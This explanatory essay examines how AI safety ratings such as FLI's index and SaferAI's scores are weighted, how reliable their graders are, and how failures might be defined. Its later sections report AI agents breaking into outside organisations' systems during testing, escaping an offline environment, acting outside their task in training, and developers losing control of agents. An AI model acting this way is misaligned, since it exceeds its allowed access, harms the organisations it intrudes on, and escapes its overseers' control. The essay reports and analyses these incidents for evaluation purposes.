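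### FLI's panel

FLI leaves more to the grader than either of these schemes does. For the July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, 35 carried over from the December edition, and sorted it into six domains. On June 3 they sent the evidence to seven reviewers, who graded each company on the domains that matched their expertise. FLI gave them grading scales but no weights for the indicators within a domain. A reviewer could, for example, give a company's treatment of whistleblowers more weight than everything else under governance.

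FLI then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and averaged the six domains to get a total.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
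| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The worst results are for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, and scored above the rest mainly for their research records and their support for outside researchers. On risk assessment, FLI reports that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without the model's help, for instance in planning an attack.

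The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so an outsider can't recalculate the totals or find out what the reviewers weighted most heavily. The published letter grades aren't enough to do either, since Anthropic's six letters convert to an average of 2.55 but its score is 2.66. FLI seems to round down when it converts scores to letters. A B- is worth 2.7, but Anthropic got a C+ for 2.66, and also for 2.67 in the December edition. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- both times, and the headline that nobody beat a C+ would have been false.

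The two ratings also share material. FLI's own reviewers graded its domain on safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied. If both ratings put Anthropic's framework first, that agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral objected that the index penalises it for releasing its models' weights. It also told the news agency AFP that FLI's framework isn't suited to how it develops models, according to a story carried by NDTV. Max Tegmark of FLI told AFP that he was "very disappointed" by Mistral's result and that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

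This explains why FLI had less evidence on Mistral, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that ignores a survey can still be right that the test is unfair to it.

The objection has some force for some indicators, such as whether customers can retrain away a model's safeguards. A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can control who retrains it, but one that has released the weights largely can't. If FLI dropped the current harms domain, which includes this indicator, Mistral's letter grades would match DeepSeek's, so the objection could well affect which developer finishes last.

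It explains much less of Mistral's place near the bottom, because Mistral also got an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. Releasing weights doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release weights too, and both got a C- for current harms.

An indicator can be unwelcome to a developer without being unfair. If anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer can't recall it, that may be a real risk to the public, even though the developer chose openness for good reasons. A rating of how hard a company tries could leave out an indicator of this risk, but a rating of how much danger the company creates should include it and also credit any safety benefits of openness, such as easier checking by outside researchers.

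### Weighting governance

SaferAI put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by a point. Anthropic's scores on the four dimensions average (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.3, and OpenAI's average (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 = 33.3. OpenAI scored higher on identification and analysis, but Anthropic's 14-point advantage in governance put it ahead overall. Without governance, OpenAI would lead 32.7 to 29.3.

If governance has weight *w* and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, Anthropic and OpenAI tie when 29.3(1 − *w*) + 49*w* = 32.7(1 − *w*) + 35*w*, which gives a *w* of about 0.19. Anthropic therefore leads at SaferAI's governance weight of 25%, but OpenAI would lead if the weight were 15%.

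Reasonable people could disagree about how much weight to give governance. It arguably deserves more than a quarter of the total, because the people in charge decide whether the company keeps its other promises. But SaferAI scores governance, like everything else, from the framework's text. Anthropic got 90% and OpenAI 25% for a culture in which staff speak up, a criterion that companies meet with written whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to such a culture. Someone who thinks a document is poor evidence of how people behave at work might weight governance at 15% for that reason alone.

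Most of the ranking is more stable than this. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places whether or not governance is counted, because the next developer is far behind. Changing the weights mostly swaps developers ranked next to each other, so a one-point lead shouldn't be taken to mean much.

### Dawes on equal weights

SaferAI counts the four dimensions equally, and equal weights have a good record. The standard way to combine information into a prediction is regression, which finds the weights that best match known outcomes in a sample. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared regression with cruder methods, including giving every input the same weight.

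One of his examples concerned psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The inputs were test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college, and the outcome was how the faculty rated the students a few years later. Predictions that weighted the inputs equally had a correlation of 0.48 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions from regression weights had a correlation of 0.38 when applied to students outside the sample used to fit the weights. The admissions committee's overall judgments, formed after reading the files, had a correlation of 0.19.

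Fitted weights do badly in small samples because they partly fit luck. If a few students from unselective colleges happened to do brilliantly, regression would give selectivity a negative weight, which would then distort predictions for the next class. Equal weights avoid that mistake, but they don't always predict better. When Dawes compared the two methods at telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones using personality test scores, regression reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34. That sample had 861 patients, compared with 111 students in the Oregon sample.

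The choice of weights also matters less when the inputs rise and fall together. Suppose two inputs are on the same scale, and one rater counts the first double while another counts both equally. The two raters' totals correlate at 0.98 if the inputs correlate at 0.5, but at only 0.87 if the inputs correlate at −0.5, meaning that developers strong on one tend to be weak on the other. Most of the ranking of SaferAI's twelve developers stays the same when the weights change because every pair of dimensions correlates positively, from 0.37 for analysis and governance to 0.91 for identification and analysis.

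Equal weighting also requires that a higher score on each input go with fewer failures. Dawes could check this because he knew how the students had turned out. Nobody can check it yet for AI developers, and if some of SaferAI's criteria are unrelated to safety, counting them equally only adds noise. Equal weighting can help rank developers, but it can't turn a score of 34% into a probability.

The inputs must also have a comparable spread. Dawes put his on a common scale before adding them, but SaferAI adds the raw percentages. Its governance scores vary much more between developers (a standard deviation of 12.0 points) than its analysis scores do (6.9), so governance has more influence on the ranking than its official 25% suggests. If each score is instead measured in standard deviations above its dimension's average and the dimensions are weighted equally, as in Dawes's method, OpenAI ranks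 first with an average of 1.53, ahead of Anthropic at 1.45.

Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing what to look at and poor at combining the information in their heads, yet FLI asks its reviewers to do the combining. This can make sense when one fact changes the meaning of another. For example, FLI's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing its non-disparagement agreement. A formula would have averaged this conduct with the company's whistleblowing policy, even though the conduct is a reason to stop trusting the policy. FLI could get some of the benefits of both formulas and judgment by having reviewers score each indicator, adding the scores with fixed weights, and requiring a written reason for any departure from the result.

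### Weakest-link rules

Any average of area scores lets a developer offset weakness in one area with strength in another. Whether this is sensible depends on how the areas interact.

Suppose a developer can stop a new danger only if it notices the danger, sets a limit that would catch it, and applies a safeguard that works. Developer A has a 70% chance of succeeding at each step. Developer B has a 100% chance at the first two and a 10% chance at the third. Both average 70%. But if the steps succeed or fail independently, A stops the danger about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and B only 10%, because noticing a danger and setting a limit don't stop it when the safeguard fails.

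Two layers that do the same job are different. If one testing team catches 90% of dangerous flaws and a second catches 20%, they catch 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 92% between them, provided they miss different things. Here a strong team really does cover for a weak one. SaferAI allows for this in places. A developer can earn its score for security measures by defining them and showing that they suffice, or through strong outside verification, whichever gives the higher score. (None of the twelve developers had outside verification strong enough for this to help.)

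SaferAI's four dimensions look more like steps than duplicate layers. Stelling and colleagues say that gaps in basic inputs, such as defining how much risk is acceptable, may limit the activities that depend on them. xAI, for example, published one of the most detailed accounts of how someone might build a biological weapon with AI, and scored 22% for identification. But its only statement on preventing theft of its models was that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". That statement earned 0%, and xAI scored 5% for treatment overall. Its total of 16% is the same as NVIDIA's, although NVIDIA's weakest dimension scored 11%.

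The strictest alternative is to score each developer by its weakest dimension. OpenAI then leads with 28%, ahead of Anthropic with 21%. Microsoft drops from 18% to 7%, and xAI drops from 16% to 5%, tying with Cohere for the lowest score.

Under this rule, a single harsh score can pull down a developer's whole rating. Some dimensions are also harder to score well on than others. The peer ceiling is 39% for analysis and 75% for governance, so a low score for analysis may partly reflect demanding criteria. Measuring scores as a share of the ceiling puts Anthropic back ahead of OpenAI, because Anthropic's weakest dimension is analysis, at 54%, and OpenAI's is governance, at 47%. The rule can also fail to distinguish between developers. Applied to FLI's domains, it would give six of the nine companies an F and put Meta level with Mistral. Applied to SaferAI's individual criteria, it would give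 every developer zero.

A geometric mean is less drastic. For four dimensions, you multiply the scores and take the fourth root, so a very low score lowers the total a lot but doesn't determine it alone. OpenAI gets 33.0 and Anthropic 32.4, still too close to mean much. xAI falls to 13.9, behind NVIDIA at 14.9.

Another option is to set a minimum score for each of the four dimensions and average the scores only of developers that meet every minimum. An insurer might prefer this, since it could refuse to cover a developer with almost no published security measures, even if that developer described the threats well. The minimums are hard to choose because nobody knows at what score a dimension becomes too weak to prevent a failure.

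## How far raters and ratings agree

SaferAI put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, and Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. A second team reading the same frameworks might have reversed both results. The likelihood of that depends on how reliable the scores are, and neither SaferAI nor FLI gives a reliability figure in its description of its method.

### Two graders, six developers

There are standard ways to calculate such a figure. In this invented example, two graders read the same evidence on six developers and give each developer a letter grade, which converts to points.

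| Developer | First grader | Second grader | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | B (3) | B (3) | 0 |
| Q | B (3) | C (2) | 1 |
| R | C (2) | D (1) | 1 |
| S | C (2) | F (0) | 4 |
| T | D (1) | D (1) | 0 |
| U | D (1) | F (0) | 1 |

The graders match on two developers out of six. That count is a poor summary, because it treats the one-grade gap on Q like the two-grade gap on S, and because people grading at random would sometimes match too. Weighted kappa deals with both problems. In its common quadratic form, you square each gap, so that big disagreements count for more, and compare the average with what chance would produce:

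κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The squared gaps above add up to 7, an average of 1.17. The chance figure is the average squared gap when each of the first grader's six grades is paired with each of the second's. Over those 36 pairs it is 2.5, so kappa is 1 − 1.17/2.5 = 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

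The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between developers. An analysis of variance splits the variation in this example into 0.80 for differences between developers, 0.30 for the second grader being harsher overall, and 0.28 for disagreements about particular developers. The ICC is therefore 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.28) = 0.58.

Someone who only wants a ranking can ignore the harshness, because it lowers every developer's grade by about the same amount. Without its 0.30, the reliability of the same twelve grades is 0.80 / 1.08 = 0.74 for ranking developers, compared with 0.58 for determining what grade each deserves. The 0.58 applies to FLI's headline that nobody beat a C+, because that claim is about the grades themselves.

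### Averaging several graders

FLI averages its reviewers' grades, which should help, since one reviewer's odd judgments partly cancel another's. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, three raters reach a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and seven reach 3.5 / 4 = 0.875, so the first few extra raters help most.

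Averaging can't make up for very poor agreement. In *Building from Scratch* (2025), a paper on matching legal terms across languages, five people rated how well systems covered the terms, and the ICC for a single rater was only 0.061. The formula predicts about 0.245 for the average of five, and the paper reports 0.244. For the same ratings, it also reports a value of 0.758 for Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that ignores differences in how harshly people rate. A reader who saw only the alpha would think the five people largely agreed.

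The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose half the variation in each rater's grades reflects how safe the companies really are, 30% reflects a mistaken belief that all the raters share, and 20% is personal to each rater. Any two raters' grades then correlate at 0.8, and the formula gives the average of seven raters a reliability of 0.97. But only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2/7), or 60%, of the variation in that average reflects real safety. Adding more raters could never raise that share above 62.5%.

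In a small field, experts read the same papers and know one another, so they may share the same mistakes. Reliability statistics can't show whether raters agree because they are right or because they have made the same mistake.

### FLI's confidential grades

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which may make reviewers more candid about companies they deal with. But outsiders therefore can't calculate a measure of agreement such as kappa or an ICC. When a company gets a C, they also can't tell whether all seven reviewers gave it a C or were split between B's and D's.

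Not every one of the seven reviewers graded every domain, so some domain averages are based on fewer than seven grades. If only three reviewers graded a domain, and each had a reliability of 0.5, the domain's average would have a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.875 if all seven had graded it.

Assigning reviewers by expertise also makes grades harder to compare between domains. The low grades that FLI reports for existential safety may be deserved, but they may also partly reflect the choice of reviewers, since the people best qualified to grade that domain may be the most worried about it. Rankings of companies within a domain are more reliable because reviewers are asked on the grading sheet to grade every company, so a harsh reviewer marks them all down.

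Changes in the panel can affect trends in the same way. If someone who grades a full point lower replaces one of seven reviewers, every average that includes their grades falls by 1/7 of a point, or about 0.14. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the totals for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud all changed by less than that. The totals for xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than 0.5, which is too much for one new reviewer to explain.

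FLI could fix most of this without naming anyone, by publishing the number of grades behind each average and how far apart they were.

For now, the closest thing to a reliability check is a comparison of editions. The December and July totals correlate at 0.96 across the eight companies in both, mostly because of the gap between the top three companies and the rest, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called substantial in December. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.14. Some rankings shifted because the companies themselves changed, so 0.14 understates the panel's reliability. Still, there is much better evidence that FLI can identify a leading group than that it can rank the companies below it.

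### SaferAI's consensus

SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, which lets outsiders check far more, but it doesn't provide two independent sets of scores. A single researcher gave the first scores on each dimension, and two reviewers then checked them. Stelling and colleagues say the team kept revising until disagreements were minimal.

The first researcher might give a passage 25% when a colleague would have given it 50% without seeing that score. On seeing the 25% next to a sensible explanation, the colleague may let it stand, or may object, and they then settle on one of the two scores. Either way, the published table has one number and no sign of a disagreement. Because the procedure ends in agreement however far apart the researchers started, that agreement can't be a measure of reliability.

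Consensus can still produce better scores, for example when one person points out a sentence the other overlooked. To also measure agreement, a team can have two people score separately, save those scores, and calculate the ICC before they talk.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about where "partially addressed" (25%) ends and "moderately addressed" (50%) begins. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) supports them with a study of similar judgments. Five experts rated language models' analyses of financial reports. They agreed more about relevance and factual accuracy than about clarity and completeness, but their agreement fell short of the usual standards of reliability on all four. Deciding whether a framework mentions outside audits is like checking a fact, while deciding how thoroughly it covers them is like judging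 completeness.

Using 65 criteria makes a developer's total more reliable than any single score, because errors on individual criteria partly cancel. Suppose each score has a random error of about 15 points and the criteria count equally. The error in a developer's total is then 15/√65, or about 1.9 points, and the error in the gap between two developers is about 2.6. SaferAI's unequal weights would make both errors somewhat larger. On these assumptions, the one-point leads of Anthropic over OpenAI and Meta over Google DeepMind are well within the error, while Anthropic's 26-point lead over Cohere is far outside it.

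A systematic difference between scorers doesn't cancel like this. For example, SaferAI's peer ceiling is almost twice as high for governance as for analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI is still immature. That is plausible, but a different person gave the first scores for governance and may have been readier to use the top of the scale. The two reviewers checked that scores were consistent across companies, which wouldn't necessarily reveal that one dimension was scored more generously than another.

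An outsider could test much of this with fairly little work for SaferAI's scores, but not for those of FLI's reviewers. They could take a random tenth of the 780 scores, regrade those 78 items from the frameworks without seeing SaferAI's numbers, and calculate a kappa.

### Ratings compared with one another

A third rating, AI Lab Watch, is a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that covers many company practices besides frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. The two ratings use different scales, so Meta's 5% and 21% don't directly contradict each other. But the companies' relative scores also differ, since SaferAI scored them almost equally and AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

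As with FLI, part of the difference is that SaferAI counts only commitments made in frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found more explicit commitments in Meta's framework on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

SaferAI and FLI appear to agree more closely. Their total scores correlate at 0.83 across the five companies that appear in both SaferAI's table and FLI's December edition, which is the closer of the two editions in time to the frameworks SaferAI read. With only five companies, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one.

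Agreement between FLI's and SaferAI's ratings would be weak confirmation even with fifty companies, because FLI relies on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain. If two raters each misjudge one framework in five independently, they both misjudge the same framework only 4% of the time. If their mistakes come from evidence they share, that figure could be 20%. An indicator unrelated to safety would also affect both ratings, and their agreement would make it appear valid.

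FLI's existential safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research. Most of FLI's evidence is still separate from that of the other two ratings, but the three ratings aren't independent.

Disagreement between raters can be more informative when they share material. In July, FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, but gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order. Both companies had published new frameworks in April 2026, so the reversal may reflect changes in the documents rather than differences in judgment.

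### What ESG raters disagree about

Investors have faced the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance practices. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so a company could rank near the top with one agency and in the middle with another.

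To find out why, they sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three sources:

| Source | Meaning | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies judge the same category with different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labour practices | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes a category, such as lobbying, that another leaves out | 38% |
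| Weight | Agencies give the same categories different importance | 6% |

Differences in weights explained little of the disagreement among these agencies, though critics of a rating often focus on the weights, which are easy to see and change. If AI ratings are similar, publishing a better weighting scheme would do little to reduce disagreement. Raters would reduce it more by agreeing on what counts as good evidence of, say, adequate security. The share of disagreement due to each cause could well differ for AI. Differences in scope seem to explain much of the dispute over Meta and Google DeepMind, since SaferAI leaves out research altogether.

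Berg and his coauthors also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. This could also affect FLI's panel, whose members know the companies well. Anthropic leads in five of FLI's six domains, which may be because it does better in each of them or because reviewers who admire it in one domain score it more generously in others.

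SaferAI's table allows a rough check of whether a rater's general impression of a company affects its scores, because the same researcher first scored three of the dimensions. If it does, those three should correlate more strongly with one another than with governance. They do, with an average correlation of 0.67 against 0.53. But treatment and governance, which had different scorers, correlate at 0.75, higher than two of the three pairs with the same scorer, and twelve companies are too few to settle whether the rater's impression had an effect.

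### Language models as graders

Raters have an obvious reason to use language models, which can read every framework in an afternoon and grade each one a hundred times. The best evidence that this could work comes from a related task, judging compliance with the EU's AI Act. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) produced 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied, and ten language models then did the same.

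The models' agreement with the median expert, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was within a point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.65 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Two of the six experts, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient, caused much of the disagreement. Without them, alpha rises to 0.79.

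Gemini's 0.86 and the experts' 0.65 are not directly comparable, because agreeing with a group's average is easier than agreeing with a single expert. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, explains that the average is less erratic than any one member. On one quality in that study, two experts agreed with each other at just 0.40, while two language models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 or better.

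A fairer comparison is how well a fourth expert would agree with the first three. If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.65, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three experts a reliability of about 0.85, and a fourth expert should correlate with that average at roughly √(0.65 × 0.85) = 0.74. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.85) both beat that, while o3 mini fell short. The statistics differ slightly, so this comparison is approximate. The better models seem to have predicted these experts' consensus about as well as another expert would have, or better, and stronger models have come out since.

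Real frameworks may be harder to grade than the fictional excerpts. A language model wrote the excerpts from instructions that specified whether and how each system should break the law, so they may have contained clearer clues than a document that a company's lawyers have edited. Each excerpt also concerned only one article of the Act.

Results on real policy documents are worse. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compared AI safety documents, most of them from governments. Five models rated, from 0 to 5, how similar two documents were on each of 15 topics. Three human experts scored two of the pairs. On average, the models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points.

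By comparison, the experts' published scores differ by an average of 0.78 points. Semitsu and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as high. That is fair for one pair of documents, where the scores give an ICC of 0.76, but generous for the other, where the ICC is 0.53. On international cooperation, the three experts scored the second pair 4, 5 and 2. They were scoring similarity rather than quality, but both tasks require a reader to turn loose policy language into a number.

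The choice of model made a large difference even with identical instructions. Semitsu and colleagues suspect that the instructions were part of the problem, because they had no detailed scoring guide or worked examples. When Marino and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient, but its scores tracked the experts' less well on all three of their other measures. A rater who adjusts the prompt until the average grade looks right may therefore make the ranking worse.

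Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, which reduces the influence of any one unusual model but doesn't remove an error that several models share. In the AI Act test, o3 mini scored excerpts 0.74 points too high on average and GPT-4o 0.46 points too high, so averaging the two would still give scores 0.60 points too high. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly too low on average. A panel therefore needs models with different errors, and a rater can identify them only by comparing the models' scores with human scores.

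The five grading models in the policy study also worked from the same passages, which one of OpenAI's models had selected as relevant from every document. The human experts received the same selection, along with model-written summaries and comparisons. If the model that made the selection had missed an important paragraph, the graders and experts could all have agreed on a wrong score.

Developers may also learn to write for automated graders. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) examined language models that judge whether other models' answers are safe, and found that they agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time. It also concluded that the judges weren't robust to superficial features of an answer, which it tested in part by having a model make answers wordier without adding information. Safety frameworks are longer and more formal than chatbot answers, so the effect may be smaller. But a company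 that knows a model will grade its framework can add fifty pages with little effort.

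## Deciding what counts as a failure

Even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't show whether developers with bad grades fail more often. Finding out requires a record of which developers failed and when, and that record depends heavily on how failure is defined. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists major safety incidents in its July index for every developer it grades. Between zero and nine of those developers count as having failed, depending on the definition.

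| What counts as a failure | Developers with one in FLI's list |
|---|---|
| Any incident on the list | All nine |
| A family's lawsuit blaming a chatbot for a death | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| A leak or theft of data from the developer's systems | DeepSeek, Mistral |
| A model acting outside its task during training | Alibaba Cloud |
| A model acting without instructions and killing someone | None |

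Anyone who defines failure after seeing the incidents can reach more or less whatever conclusion they like about the grades. The grades look excellent if failures are data leaks, because the developers involved, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the two lowest scores, but they look backwards if failures are instead deaths that families blame on chatbots, since those cases involve OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which rank second and third.

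### Five choices

A usable failure label specifies in advance the type of event, its severity, who is responsible, which date counts and how long to watch.

Suppose Developer A hires a contractor to test how well an unreleased model can hack. The contractor sets up the test badly, and in March the model gets into a clinic's server and reads patient records, damaging nothing. The contractor notices in May. In June, a rater gives Developer A a C. Developer A learns of the break-in in July and tells the public in September.

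| Choice | Counts against Developer A | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Any unauthorised entry by its models | Harm from released products only |
| Severity | Reading confidential records | Losses above $100 million |
| Attribution | A developer answers for its contractors | Whoever ran the test answers |
| Date | Disclosure, in September | Occurrence, in March |
| Observation period | All of 2026 | The year after the June grade, by date of occurrence |

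Even the type of event can be hard to pin down. FLI's indicator covers incidents involving a company's "AI products". An unreleased model isn't obviously a product, but FLI lists an Alibaba research agent that misbehaved in training. Officials and reporters can also describe the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI had "released" the experimental model involved. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) describes models breaking out of an offline space. A label limited to released models would cover this attack only if "released" is accurate.

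Wei and Heim (2026) offer a useful severity scale in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A hazard is a flaw in a system, a situation exposes that flaw to the outside world, a near miss could have caused harm, and a harm event caused harm. They count near misses and harm events as incidents, but note that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

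A break-in where the model only reads files is hard to classify as either a near miss or a harm event. OpenAI's agents got into four Australian government websites, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that they accessed anyone's medical or criminal records. Agents from several developers read personal data at Indian organisations, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. A label that requires exposure of personal data would include the Indian cases and, if OpenAI is right, exclude the Australian one.

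Attributing a failure is harder when another company or a user is involved. When families sued Google over deaths linked to chatbots from Character.AI, Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that managed its own models. Developer A has less of an excuse, because it chose the contractor and handed over the model. If contractors' mistakes didn't count, a developer could improve its record by sending its riskiest tests elsewhere. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares whoever releases an agent to a dog owner, who can't blame the dog for going rogue. That comparison works for agents that act on their own, but less well when a user sets out to misuse a model. A label might include those cases only if the developer's safeguards failed.

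Whether an event counts as before or after a grade can depend on which date is used. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the breaches happened in June, but OpenAI discovered them in August and told the Australian authorities only in September. The date of occurrence is the right one to use, because a forecast can be tested only by events that happen after it. But "June" isn't precise enough here, since FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

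A rater also has to be willing to revise labels after the rating period ends. On November 16, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outsiders had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has tested the claim, but because of it, any label given for 2026 at the end of December would be provisional.

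It probably makes sense to record the clinic breach as a 2026 failure for Developer A, with a note on the contractor's role. Because the breach happened in March, it can't be used to test whether the June grade was a good forecast.

### Public incident databases

People looking for ready-made labels will probably start with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted incidents that editors filter. Most of its top contributors come from civil society. Wei and Heim say that databases like it often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

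A public record of failures is likely to work best when a victim knows about the harm and complains. It misses break-ins that nobody outside the developer has noticed. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said in October that none of the Indian organisations had detected the AI agents in their systems. The agency learned of these cases from the AI companies and didn't publish the companies' names, so the public can't record these 2026 incidents against any particular developer.

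Even with a complete database, someone would have to judge how serious each event was. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the database's reports by severity, cause and type of risk. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers' weighted kappa on severity was only 0.31. Several models agreed at least that well with the answers the reviewers settled on after discussion, but that is a low standard. If a label counts only incidents above some level of severity, two careful readers will often disagree about whether a developer failed.

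MIT warns that the models can also invent details and bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale. On the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models initially agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human standard, but the researchers developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. When each model rated the same reports three times, Opus gave matching answers 94% of the time on average, while the least consistent model did so 69% of the time.

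The wording of a definition can matter enormously, as an older experiment at a nuclear operator found. For de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, GPT-4 read staff reports and picked out the safety events. Human reviewers had marked about 10% of the reports as safety events. Under a broad definition that included any unsafe condition, GPT-4 agreed with them on only 29% of 100,000 reports and wrongly flagged about 70,000. Later wording listed specific criteria and excluded very unlikely harms, and agreement rose to 79%. (Calling every report harmless would have scored about 90% while missing every safety event.)

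The company's strong safety culture was part of the trouble. Staff tended to connect almost everything to safety, because that was how work got priority. A careful AI developer's internal records could look alarming for the same reason.

### Reports required by law

Developers know about many incidents that never reach a public database, so laws that make them report should help. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody might well not qualify. The state keeps individual reports out of public records,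 and the anonymised summaries it is due to publish from 2027 won't help anyone who needs a label for each developer.

The EU's AI Act requires reports to regulators of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Here too, an agent that reads some files and leaves could fall below the threshold. According to Wei and Heim, China requires companies to report illegal content, which is a different kind of event. Labels that rely on mandatory reports would therefore mean different things for companies in different countries.

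No law can make a developer report what it hasn't noticed. Reporting systems also tend to aim either at learning from accidents or at punishing those responsible. Wei and Heim explain that these aims often conflict, because people who expect a fine have reason to keep quiet. American aviation avoids this conflict by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system.

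Aviation also has some measure of how many incidents go unreported. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. There is no comparable estimate for AI incidents, so an absence of reports could mean that a developer is safe or that it doesn't report its incidents.

### The break-ins of 2026

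By late September 2026, four of the nine developers FLI rates had disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation. Those four, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google (the parent of Google DeepMind), are also the ones FLI rates highest.

The best-known cases, the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches in Australia, were OpenAI's. Anthropic said in July that Claude had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and by October it had disclosed at least four cases of models hacking external systems, according to The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says*. KPBS reports that Meta also found its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

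There are 126 ways to choose four developers from nine, so if every group of four were equally likely, the chance of getting exactly FLI's top four would be about 0.8%. The grades would then be misleading about this kind of failure, since the developers with the best grades had all of the known cases.

That figure calls for a lot of caution. Neither FLI nor the news outlets made this comparison, and it was made after the fact, using a type of incident already known to have affected these four companies. A match with the bottom four, or on some other type of incident, would have looked just as striking. If there were ten independent types to choose from, each affecting four developers, the chance that at least one would match either the top four or the bottom four would be 1 − (124/126)^10, or about 15%.

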